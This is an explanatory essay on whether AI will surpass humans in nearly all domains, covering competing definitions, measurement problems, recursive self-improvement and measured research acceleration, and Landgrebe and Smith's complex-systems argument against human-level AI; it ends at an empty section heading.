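# Whether AI will outperform humans in nearly all domains of activity

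## What it means to outperform people in nearly all domains

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things people do with their minds, such as reasoning, learning and understanding language. For most of the field's history, each machine did one thing. A single system can now write, program, translate and prove theorems. Researchers, companies and governments debate the much broader claim that machines will eventually do almost everything people do, from research and management to physical work and politics, and do it better. Many forecasts of mass unemployment assume some version of this claim, as do many forecasts in which AI systems take control of the world from people.

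Mathematicians, philosophers, companies and survey researchers have worded the claim differently over sixty years, and a machine that satisfies one version can fall well short of another.

### The main wordings

The oldest version still in regular use comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (as reproduced in the quotation archive organism.earth). Good set the bar this high because designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any person could, and its successors could do the same.

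The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a slightly weaker standard than "all". *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. The definition most people now quote comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which a superintelligence far surpasses "the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The later definition refers to "humans" rather than "the best human brains".

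Surveys needed a more concrete definition. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) instead of using "human-level" because they wanted a term that would not provoke the experts they were polling. They defined HLMI as machine intelligence that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical ...", a much lower standard than Good's. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, used the same term with a stricter definition, under which HLMI is achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply ...". The survey also asked about the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

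Using one abbreviation for two definitions causes confusion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, at one point attaches Müller and Bostrom's wording to forecasts that Grace and colleagues collected using the stricter definition.

AI companies mostly use the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The charter of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The AI evaluation group METR dates the charter to 2018.

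| Wording | Better than (or as good as) whom | At what | Must it be cheaper? | Room for exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraintelligent machine (Good) | the cleverest individual | all intellectual activities | no | none |
| Superintelligence, 1998 (Bostrom) | the best human brains | practically every field | no | a few fields |
| Superintelligence, 2014 book | "humans" | virtually all domains of interest | no | a few domains |
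| HLMI, early (Müller and Bostrom) | a typical human | most professions | no | almost half of professions |
| AGI (OpenAI) | "humans" | most economically valuable work | no | almost half of such work, and everything unpaid |
| HLMI, later (Grace and colleagues) | human workers | every task | yes | only where being human is itself an advantage |
| Full automation of labour (Grace and colleagues) | human workers | every occupation | yes | only where being human is itself an advantage |

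### Better than whom

One expert who replied to Müller and Bostrom could not say what a "typical human" was. The objection is fair, because people differ in upbringing, schooling and the tools available to them. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and unsuitable as a definition.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to an AI system and a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, then reporting what share of the adults the system beats. But most adults are beginners at most skilled work. A system could beat 99% of such a sample at reading X-rays and still lose to every radiologist, because a sample of a few hundred adults may contain no radiologists. An earlier DeepMind scale, "Levels of AGI", avoids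 this problem from its "competent" level upwards by ranking systems against skilled adults. According to *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), an "expert" system on this scale reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults and a "superhuman" one beats them all. Actual comparisons are often less careful than either proposal. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) criticizes AI researchers for tending to use whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students or collaborators.

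The strictest standard compares AI with the best expert in each field. Sarma and colleagues list one such definition, an AI that matches or exceeds the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. No human comes near that standard, since even a great chemist is not also a top lawyer. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) reject it for that reason and compare AI with "a well-educated adult" instead. "Better than humans" can therefore mean better than any one person across all domains, or better than the best person in each domain.

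Even the second reading compares the machine with individuals, but organisations do a great deal of important work. Bostrom argued in 1998 that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences. They do things no individual can, but they are not intellects, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". A machine could therefore be much smarter than the best human brain and still do worse than a large laboratory or a finance ministry.

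The comparison also depends on which tools each side may use. Grace and colleagues specify that the machine must be unaided, but do not say what the human workers may use. If workers may consult the machine being tested, it can hardly outperform them, because a worker with nothing to add can submit its answer and tie. The machine does better only where human involvement makes the result worse, slower or more expensive. Burnell and colleagues would test an AI system together with its built-in tools, though they concede that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) criticises judging AI by whether it beats people at separate tasks.

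### At what, at what price, and with how many exceptions

Tasks, jobs and problems are different things. Grace and colleagues asked about tasks and about occupations in nearly the same words, and got forecasts about seventy years apart. They find this surprising because an occupation seems to be a set of tasks, or one complicated task, so a machine that did every task better should also do every job better. Respondents evidently pictured something different when asked about occupations. Problems differ from both tasks and jobs. Cutting crime in a city is neither a task in the survey's sense nor any one person's occupation. Thousands of jobs affect crime, and doing each of them better may or may not reduce it.

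Some definitions leave out whole areas of life. OpenAI's covers economically valuable work, so it is unclear at best whether it includes raising one's own children or taking part in local politics. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical skill from AGI because they want to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors". They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a machine that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and affordably than people.

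Price matters because a machine that matches a human at any price would have very different immediate effects on society from one that does so at a human's price, according to a 2014 post for the online *Superintelligence Reading Group*. The post also warns against treating the replacement of workers as proof of ability. Almost everyone used to work in farming, and machines took over most of that work, so if lost jobs were the measure, tractors would have counted as human-level long ago.

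"Most" and "nearly all" are vague. Müller and Bostrom regretted not having said whether they meant most professions or the professions that most working people have. Suppose a country has 1,000 professions, and machines master 600 rare ones that employ a tenth of the workforce. The machines have then mastered most professions, but nine in ten workers still have jobs the machines cannot do.

The later surveys make their own exception by telling respondents to ignore aspects of work "for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as jury service. The limits of this exception are unclear. If voters want a human to represent them, much of politics falls under it, and a machine could count as better at every task even if it couldn't hold a seat in parliament.

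Whether a chess program outperforms people depends on which of these definitions is used. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) counts this as superhuman performance on a single task, and *AI as IA* (2025), borrowing a term from Bostrom, calls Deep Blue a domain-specific superintelligence. The "Levels of AGI" scale ranks it one step lower, at the 99th percentile of skilled players, and puts later programs such as Stockfish on the top step. Deep Blue fails the condition about price because it was a purpose-built supercomputer, while Stockfish passes because it is free to download. Even Stockfish fails if the standard is replacing professional players, who also teach, write and draw crowds who come to watch people play. The jury exception might excuse the crowds, but it does not excuse the teaching. Neither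 program meets the standard of nearly all domains, since both only play chess.

### No agreed list, and sometimes no score

Judging whether AI outperforms people in nearly all domains requires a list of domains, and existing lists differ. Hendrycks and colleagues use ten: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. They took these from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists built from decades of test results. Burnell and colleagues also use ten: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving and social cognition.

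The two lists have the same number of domains but divide abilities differently. Speed is a domain on one list and a separate measurement on the other. Burnell and colleagues list social skill as its own domain, while Hendrycks and colleagues spread it across common sense, vision and reasoning. The parent theory also allows a longer list. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory domains from the version they started with.

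Both lists describe mental faculties, not activities such as running a hospital, nursing or negotiating a treaty. Concluding that a system with strong faculties would succeed at the activities that draw on them requires a further assumption. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any one faculty to fail at some things most people can do, but they say only that a system above the human median in all ten would probably do well in "many real-world contexts".

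Whether a system outperforms people in nearly all domains also depends on how its scores are combined. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines superintelligence as superhuman ability across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest, but it also describes a formal measure of intelligence that averages performance over every task a computer could in principle carry out. In an average, strength in one domain can offset weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that under their own scheme, a system could score 90% overall while scoring zero on long-term memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia.

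Some activities have no agreed score. A proof or a chess game is a checkable task, meaning that anybody can quickly score the result against a fixed standard. Choosing a research question or leading an organisation is an open-ended task, in which deciding what counts as a good result is part of the work. Creativity falls between the two. Psychologists commonly require a creative product to be both new and good, but Burnell and colleagues point out that judgments of "good" are highly subjective, especially when the product has features nobody has seen before.

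When no standard is fixed, whoever picks one often has an interest in the result. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a press report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as an AI able to generate $100 billion in profit, and object that the iPhone earned billions without being intelligent. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) checked the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. The claim held under the family based on task performance but not under three others. Under the fifth, based on economic substitution, it could not be judged without evidence that machines were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts on particular machines have aged, but the disagreement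 between the definitions does not depend on those machines.

### Can it happen, will it happen, and what would follow

People who argue about the claim often answer different questions. One is whether it is possible for machines to outperform people in nearly all domains. Another is whether they will, which also depends on money, effort, law and whether anyone chooses to build them. A third is what would follow, since a machine can exist for years before it changes how most people live. To keep these questions separate, Grace and colleagues told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption", though they suspect that some thought about adoption anyway. Sarma and colleagues separate the first existence of a capability from its use in ordinary products and workplaces, and from its measurable effect on society. They observe that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist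 who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

The dispute draws partly on the idea of a complex system, which comes from outside computing. A complex system has many parts that adapt to one another, so nobody can predict the whole by studying the parts one at a time. Economies, ecosystems and cities are standard examples. When a city widens a road, drivers change their routes, which changes the traffic the planners had measured.

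Critics use "reductionism" here to mean treating a problem as only a well-defined calculation or a sum of separable parts. A critic might call the lists of ten faculties reductionist, or the belief that a clever enough machine could work out the answer to poverty. But much of science succeeds by breaking things into parts, so the criticism is right only where the parts cannot be separated.

Four positions dominate the argument:

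- Machines will surpass people almost everywhere, because they have already done so in one field after another and nobody has found a reason for the process to stop at the human level.
- No machine can match human intelligence, because the mind is a complex system that no one can capture in the kind of mathematics a computer runs on.
- Greater intelligence will not solve social problems, because what makes them hard is conflict over aims and the unpredictable reactions of the people involved.
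- Institutions set the limits, because laws, organisations and habits determine how far and how fast any machine's ability takes effect.

Only the first two directly contradict each other. Someone can expect machines to beat every expert on every test and still think that parliaments, hospitals and disputes between neighbours will go on much as before.

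## The case that AI will surpass people almost everywhere

Good's point that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better ones does not show that anyone will build the first. That takes a longer case with five premises:

1. Human abilities come from a physical system, so nothing bars a machine from having them.
2. Human ability is no natural ceiling, because evolution worked under tight limits on skull size, energy and signal speed.
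3. Different abilities share enough machinery that general training raises most of them together.
4. Investment and research will continue.
5. AI will take over AI research and speed up the rest.

Bostrom's 2014 book and *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), both argue at length for several of these. MIRI is a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

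Premises 1, 2 and 4 are enough to show that machines will surpass people in some domains, as chess programs did long ago. To conclude that they will do so in nearly all domains, we also need either premise 3 or the assumption that researchers will work through the remaining domains one by one until few are left. Premise 5 mostly bears on how soon this happens, though some people also use it to make up for a weak premise 3.

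### No barrier and no ceiling

A surgeon's skill comes from a brain and a body, and both obey ordinary physics. So at least one arrangement of matter can do surgery, and no law of physics forbids another from doing it too. This conclusion is weak, because the right arrangement might not be a digital computer, and even if it is, people might never find the program. Critics who hold that no machine can match the mind focus on these two possibilities.

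The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, quoted by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ basic arithmetic operations per second would be enough to do a brain's work, given the right software. A single high-end AI chip already performs about that many. If Carlsmith is right, what's missing is the software, which he warned "may be very hard to create".

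Mitchell quotes the estimate to object to it. The paper describes four fallacies behind overconfident predictions about AI, including the belief that intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell draws on research into embodied cognition, the theory that people's concepts depend on perception, movement and emotion. The brain systems people use to think are closely linked to those they use to sense and move, and many abstract ideas rest on physical metaphors. If the theory is right, a machine that copied only the brain's computing power would lack much of what makes people capable.

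The usual reply is that this evidence concerns how people acquire their abilities, and a machine may reach the same results by another route. The definitions of superintelligence and HLMI concern only results. Language models learned to write essays and programs without a body. The objection is stronger for work that consists of handling objects and people, such as nursing. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, argues in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could leave people very little chance of competing with it. Even if he is right, such a system could win a contest for power and still be bad at nursing.

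Premise 2 is better supported. Evolution could not simply enlarge the brain, because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and a much wider birth canal would have made it harder to walk upright. An engineer who wants ten times the computing power can often connect ten times as many chips. MIRI adds that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. MIRI concedes that computers use far more energy than brains for comparable work, but a data centre can draw on a power grid, while a brain's energy is limited by what a person can eat.

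Because electronic circuits switch faster than neurons, a machine that only equalled the best human scientist could do many times as much thinking in a day. That alone would put it ahead on most desk work, even though faster switching does not improve its judgement. It would gain much less on work that has to wait for outside events, such as a crop growing or a committee meeting.

MIRI also cites the history of AI progress. Programs for the board game Go went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest in about a year. That was unusually fast; chess programs took about thirty years to go from beating amateurs to beating Kasparov. Both games are evidence that progress does not stop at the human level, but only Go is evidence that machines pass through the human range quickly.

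Some tasks have a limit on how well anyone can do them, however well evolution equipped people for them. A superintelligence could only draw against a careful child at noughts and crosses. If many important activities are like this, machines might only match people in those activities.

### Whether abilities rise together

Mitchell's other three fallacies concern premise 3. One is the belief that every success at a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence. Journalists and companies described Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 as first steps towards it. Mitchell repeats the engineer Stuart Dreyfus's comparison that this is like claiming the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

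The comparison suits Deep Blue, whose chess-playing machinery was useless for translation or medicine, better than it suits later systems. Google researchers designed the transformer, the network structure behind today's language models, to improve machine translation. The same structure also proved good at predicting text in general and producing images. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives a second example. Developers first built "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, to solve high-school mathematics and simple programming tasks, and people now use them in many other fields.

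The transformer shows that one method works in many domains if someone supplies data for each. Reasoning models are better evidence for premise 3, because practice in one domain seems to have improved their performance in others. Without that improvement across domains, a general method would still make machines capable in many of them, but developers would have to collect examples and set standards for each one, and some domains might never be worth the effort.

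Another of the fallacies is to assume that what people find easy is easy for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that computers could reach adult level on intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old's perception and movement. People evolved to see and move over a very long time and are unaware of how much skill it takes. Mitchell's list of things that are hard for machines is partly out of date, since it included carrying on a conversation, which language models now do routinely. But the general warning still holds. Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, gives the example of GPT-6, which can solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, but cannot do the job of Patel's video editor.

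The remaining fallacy is treating a name as evidence of an ability. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained of "wishful mnemonics", such as calling part of a program UNDERSTAND and then assuming that it understands. Mitchell finds the same habit in the names of tests. When programs beat people on a "reading comprehension" test, headlines said that computers read better than people, although programs could often score well by exploiting statistical quirks in the questions. Her warning is sound, but it leaves open whether abilities rise together. It also applies less to some recent results, such as the mathematical proofs of 2026. No one had solved those problems before, so AI could not have exploited quirks in an answer key. The proofs are therefore evidence of real mathematical ability, though much weaker evidence that AI could run a school.

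On the whole, the evidence supports a weaker version of premise 3, that successive models have improved at most things people do with text, code and images, though very unevenly. Patel says both that GPT-6 is far better than GPT-3 at "basically everything" and that current AI is worse than people at almost everything. Both can be true, since a system can improve at everything and still trail people at most things. For AI to outperform people in nearly all domains, the abilities that lag must keep improving until they also pass the human level.

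### Whether the money will last

AI researchers have said before that human-level machines were near. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, expected that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In Mitchell's account, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert then showed how limited an early kind of neural network was, critical government reviews appeared in Britain and the United States, and both countries cut funding sharply. Enthusiasm returned in the 1980s with "expert systems", programs built from rules that specialists wrote down. These failed in situations the rules didn't cover, and a second "AI winter" began. Mitchell, who finished a doctorate in 1990, was advised at the time to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off job applications.

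The cycle has not continued so far, although Mitchell thought in 2021 that it probably would. One reason is that customers now pay for much of the work. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. The companies spend much of this revenue on more computing power, which helps them build better models and earn more.

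No industry can grow eightfold a year for long, because it would soon be larger than the world economy. The scale of the spending also makes the industry vulnerable. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says that AI infrastructure accounted for most of the growth in America's GDP at the end of 2025, and that about a third of the computing power coming online in 2026 is for two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. If either ran short of customers, a lot of construction would stop.

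Research could also stop because people decide to stop it. MIRI argues that progress will not stop at the human level, and it makes this argument to persuade governments to halt progress before then. Christiano thinks AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can keep their models and research secrets from being stolen. A pause or a third AI winter would delay the point at which machines surpass people, but would prevent it only if the halt were permanent. The earlier winters ended. Work on neural networks continued through them, and around 2010 larger datasets and faster chips made it the centre of the field.

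### How AI research could feed on itself

Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. One lap of the loop goes like this:

1. A company sets its current model to work on AI research, where it writes code, proposes experiments, runs them and sifts training data.
2. Some of the experiments turn up methods that get the same ability from less computing.
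3. The company uses these methods to train a better model.
4. The better model can do research tasks that the old one could not, or does the old tasks with less computing, so research speeds up.

The next round of improvement may be shorter or longer than the last. Better models do research faster, but researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work. Bostrom's 2014 book expresses the rate of improvement as the effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to being improved.

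Suppose each doubling of AI ability makes research run *s* times as fast, and the next doubling takes *d* times as much work as the last. Each doubling then takes *d*/*s* times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if *d* is smaller than *s*, while if *d* is larger, AI keeps improving but ever more slowly. The table shows some invented cases in which the first doubling takes a year.

| Research speed-up per doubling (*s*) | Extra work for the next doubling (*d*) | Months per doubling | Result |
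|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 12, 9, 6.8 | accelerates |
| 2 | 2 | 12, 12, 12 | steady |
| 2 | 3 | 12, 18, 27 | fades |
| 1.41 | 1.5 | 12, 12.7, 13.5 | fades |

In the first three rows, AI that is twice as good does research twice as fast. The loop then accelerates only if each doubling of the total research done so far more than doubles the AI's ability.

The last row accounts for researchers' need for computing power to test their ideas. A common simple model treats labour and computing as equally important, so that research output is the square root of their product. If AI doubles the labour while the stock of chips stays the same, research runs only 1.41 times as fast, and the same ideas that produced acceleration in the first row now produce a slowdown. Under this model, progress accelerates only if each doubling of research yields more than two doublings of ability.

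Even that model may be too generous, because in it labour can make up for missing chips indefinitely. If researchers cannot learn more without running more experiments, extra thinking soon adds nothing. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that an explosion on a fixed stock of chips requires labour to be a good substitute for computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several shortages that could slow the loop: human labour, and computing power for experiments, for running the AI researchers, and for training new models.

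Tasks that AI cannot yet do also slow the loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between the share of research tasks that AI can perform and how much of that work it does per unit of computing. Efficiency gains alone eventually stop speeding up research, because the tasks left to people limit the overall pace. If AI instantly did the tasks that used to fill nine tenths of a project's time, and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would still take a tenth as long as before. For the loop to keep accelerating, AI has to keep taking over more kinds of research task, including judging what is worth trying.

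### Measurements at Anthropic

Until recently, nearly all of this was theory. The most direct evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, a small team examined internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

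The estimate is loose. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the tests are analysed, and it drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the finding that matters most for what happens next.

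Taken at face value, a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to the researchers. Cotra (2026) works this out in stages in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment.

A model's ability depends on how much computing goes into training it and how efficient the methods are. If AI speeds up only the methods, they must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall rate of progress. For example, if methods and computing each supplied half of the growth, the methods' contribution would have to triple. Cotra assumes that methods improve two to three times as fast. If labour and computing matter equally, as in the square-root model, labour must increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra's rough estimate is ten times, because good ideas also run out sooner when people find them faster. Anthropic's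 staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the acceleration is due to AI. When researchers become more productive, their company has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments, which also speeds up research. After accounting for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. METR had ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the explanation, but computing power for experiments is a separate input.

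A self-sustaining loop would speed up even with no new chips or staff, but Anthropic was adding chips. Its figures show that the loop exists and is already strong, but they don't show that *d* is smaller than *s*, and one year of data could hardly do so.

### Machines have helped build machines for decades

Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes and extends a historical objection that the software engineer Ramez Naam made in 2010. Intel uses computers to design its chips, and faster chips make those computers better at designing the next ones. Naam regards Intel, with its large teams of people and machines, as a superhuman intelligence that improves itself. Yet its growth slowed as it got bigger, and so did Google's. Naam argues that positive feedback is common but that negative feedback usually restrains it.

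Magnus Vinding, a philosopher, adds that human programmers may not be the main limit on building better machines. If a million times as many agents suddenly began writing software, the supply of chips and energy would soon limit progress. Most engines and power plants already reach 15 to 40 per cent of the efficiency that physics allows, so nobody, however clever, can double their efficiency more than a couple of times. Vinding treats the question of whether intelligence can explode as a question of whether the whole economy can grow explosively.

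The best reply to the Intel example is that Intel automated only part of its loop. Better chips sped up the simulations, but hundreds of engineers still did the rest of each design at human speed, so *s* stayed close to 1. Premise 5 concerns a loop in which AI does the engineers' work as well. Nobody has yet run such a loop, so Intel's history cannot show what it would do. Vinding's point about chips and energy is harder to answer. AI companies can improve software on the chips they already have, but the economists' models leave open how far they can take this.

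Even if Naam and Vinding are right that the self-improvement loop fades, AI would still improve, only without an explosion. Given enough time, it could overtake people in one domain after another. Their objection therefore counts much more against forecasts of a sudden leap than against the claim that machines will eventually do nearly everything better than people.

### From AI research to everything else

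Some adherents do rely on the loop to extend AI's abilities to the domains where it is still weak. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) explains why he recently changed his mind along these lines. He had been known for arguing that AI models lacked basic learning abilities that workers need. He still thinks they do, but he was swayed by how fast AI advanced in mathematics, where a proof is either right or wrong.

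Patel expects AI research to suit machines even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, and a new theory often matters more to them than a long list of solved problems. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields. But AI companies care mainly about whether a change makes a model better, and they can measure that. A machine that tries thousands of combinations of known ideas could make great progress without any deep theory. On Patel's account, such machines could make as much progress in one year as there was from GPT-3 to GPT-6, and the resulting models would be able to learn the jobs that current models cannot do.

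One of Patel's readers, Cindy Wu, objected that somebody has to define a measure before a machine can improve on it, and that turning vague goals into measures nobody can cheat is most of the work. Patel answers that good general measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel also paid for a study that compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. The data improved mainly through better filtering and better machine-written text, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in any other field.

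That answers part of Wu's objection by making it plausible that AI could take over most of the work of improving models in general. But a model that predicts text very well and masters new games in minutes might still manage a hospital badly, and no quick test would reveal it. Patel's argument that AI will surpass people in nearly all domains depends on measurable learning ability carrying over to work that nobody knows how to score.

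## The case that no machine can match human intelligence

Even if no law of physics forbids a machine from doing what a brain does, people might never find the right program. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2022) argue that nobody will, for mathematical reasons. Jobst Landgrebe founded the German AI company Cognotekt, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. They regard the mind as a physical process, but of a kind that a computer cannot reproduce, and they put a machine with human intelligence in the same class as a perpetual motion machine. The second edition, Landgrebe and Smith (2025), keeps the core argument.

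### The argument from complex systems

The argument has five steps:

1. Human intelligence is a capacity of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system.
2. The only way to build a machine with that capacity is to emulate the system in software.
3. An emulation needs a mathematical model that predicts how the system will behave.
4. Mathematics cannot model complex systems well enough for that.
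5. So a machine that equals human intelligence is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", such as a pendulum clock, whose behaviour a few equations capture almost exactly. In his review of their book, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) lists the seven properties that make a system complex in their sense, and calls a system with all seven "fully complex".

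| Property | What it means | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Evolving make-up | Parts come and go, and new kinds of part appear | A school gets new pupils, new subjects and, one year, smartphones |
| Interactions that depend on the part | Parts play different roles and can change them | In a busy restaurant, the dishwasher starts chopping vegetables |
| Overlaid forces | Several physical forces act at once | On ice, gravity pulls a walker down while electrical forces between shoe and ice supply the grip |
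| Non-ergodicity | What happens to one case over time differs from the average over many cases | A gambler goes broke in a game that pays well on average |
| Drivenness | A supply of energy stops the system from settling down | A pan of water keeps bubbling while the gas is on |
| Context-dependence | The line between the system and its surroundings keeps moving | A stranger joins a conversation, and the same joke is now rude |
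| Chaos | Tiny differences at the start grow into large ones | Move the cue ball by a hair, and the snooker balls end up somewhere else |

The mathematical argument rests mainly on non-ergodicity. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, illustrate it with an example from Ole Peters. A coin toss multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two is 1.05, so the average wealth across all possible players grows 5% a round. But one win and one loss multiply a player's money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a player with ordinary luck loses about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, the average after 100 rounds is about $13,000 because a few players have become enormously rich, while the typical player has about 50 cents.

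Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. Training adjusts a model until it makes few errors on a set of examples. The model can be expected to make few errors on later cases only if they come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of case turn up as often as they did in the examples. People and their surroundings keep changing, so Landgrebe and Smith conclude that this condition never holds for human intelligence.

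The gamble does not support that conclusion. Its rules never change, and a few lines of code can simulate it exactly. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example does not generalise to real complex systems. Their case rests on systems whose rules change, and they are right that good results in training do not guarantee success there. But a machine may still succeed without that guarantee. Doctors who trained before 2020 had never seen a case of Covid-19, but they had useful knowledge from treating other lung infections. Landgrebe and Smith agree that people respond well to situations they have never met, and they call this ability intelligence. Whether machines can have it depends on how much new situations share with old ones and how much of that a machine learns, and the mathematics of non-ergodic processes does not answer either question.

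### Whether the impossibility is mathematical

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, focuses on the word "cannot" in step 4. It might mean that nobody now knows how to model complex systems, or that no method could ever exist. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) concludes that the book asserts the second but gives evidence only for the first.

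Landgrebe and Smith say they mean impossibility in the sense that Alan Turing proved for the halting problem. Turing supposed that a program could tell whether any given program would eventually stop, and derived a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith's book contains no comparable proof. They survey the mathematics available today, show where it falls short, and often limit their claims to "known" or "existing" methods. They answer that the missing mathematics would have to be a bigger advance than the invention of calculus, and that leading physicists such as Feynman and Heisenberg ruled it out. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either. He adds that a textbook they rely on for their account of complex systems calls such systems "algorithmic" and rejects the idea that nobody will ever understand them.

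Saba (2022), reviewing *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, thought it perhaps the strongest argument ever made against human-level AI, but objected that "never" does not follow from the limits of known mathematics. Saba also objected that people can build things they cannot model. This second objection is stronger because it would hold even if the missing mathematics were never developed. A programmer can write a program that rewrites itself as it runs, and no general method will predict what it does, yet it runs on an ordinary computer. Landgrebe and Smith cite the halting problem as their model of impossibility, but it also supports Saba's objection, since people write programs even though no method can predict the behavior of every program.

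Some defenders of AI try to refute step 4 with physics. They cite the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, according to which a universal computer, if necessary a quantum one, can simulate any finite physical system. They argue that a brain is such a system, so a computer could simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is a conjecture, that using it would require the equations and the exact starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can measure, and that even a perfect simulation of one brain would not predict an open environment.

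The second answer is strong. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous reader's review on a popular blog, points out that biologists had mapped all the connections between a certain roundworm's neurons, of which there are only 302, and still could not model its behaviour. The third answer is weak, because the brain being simulated could not predict an open environment either, and an exact simulation would cope just as well as the original. So the physical argument shows at most that copying a brain is possible in principle, and Landgrebe and Smith have good reason to think it is hopeless in practice.

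### Copying a brain and beating it at a task

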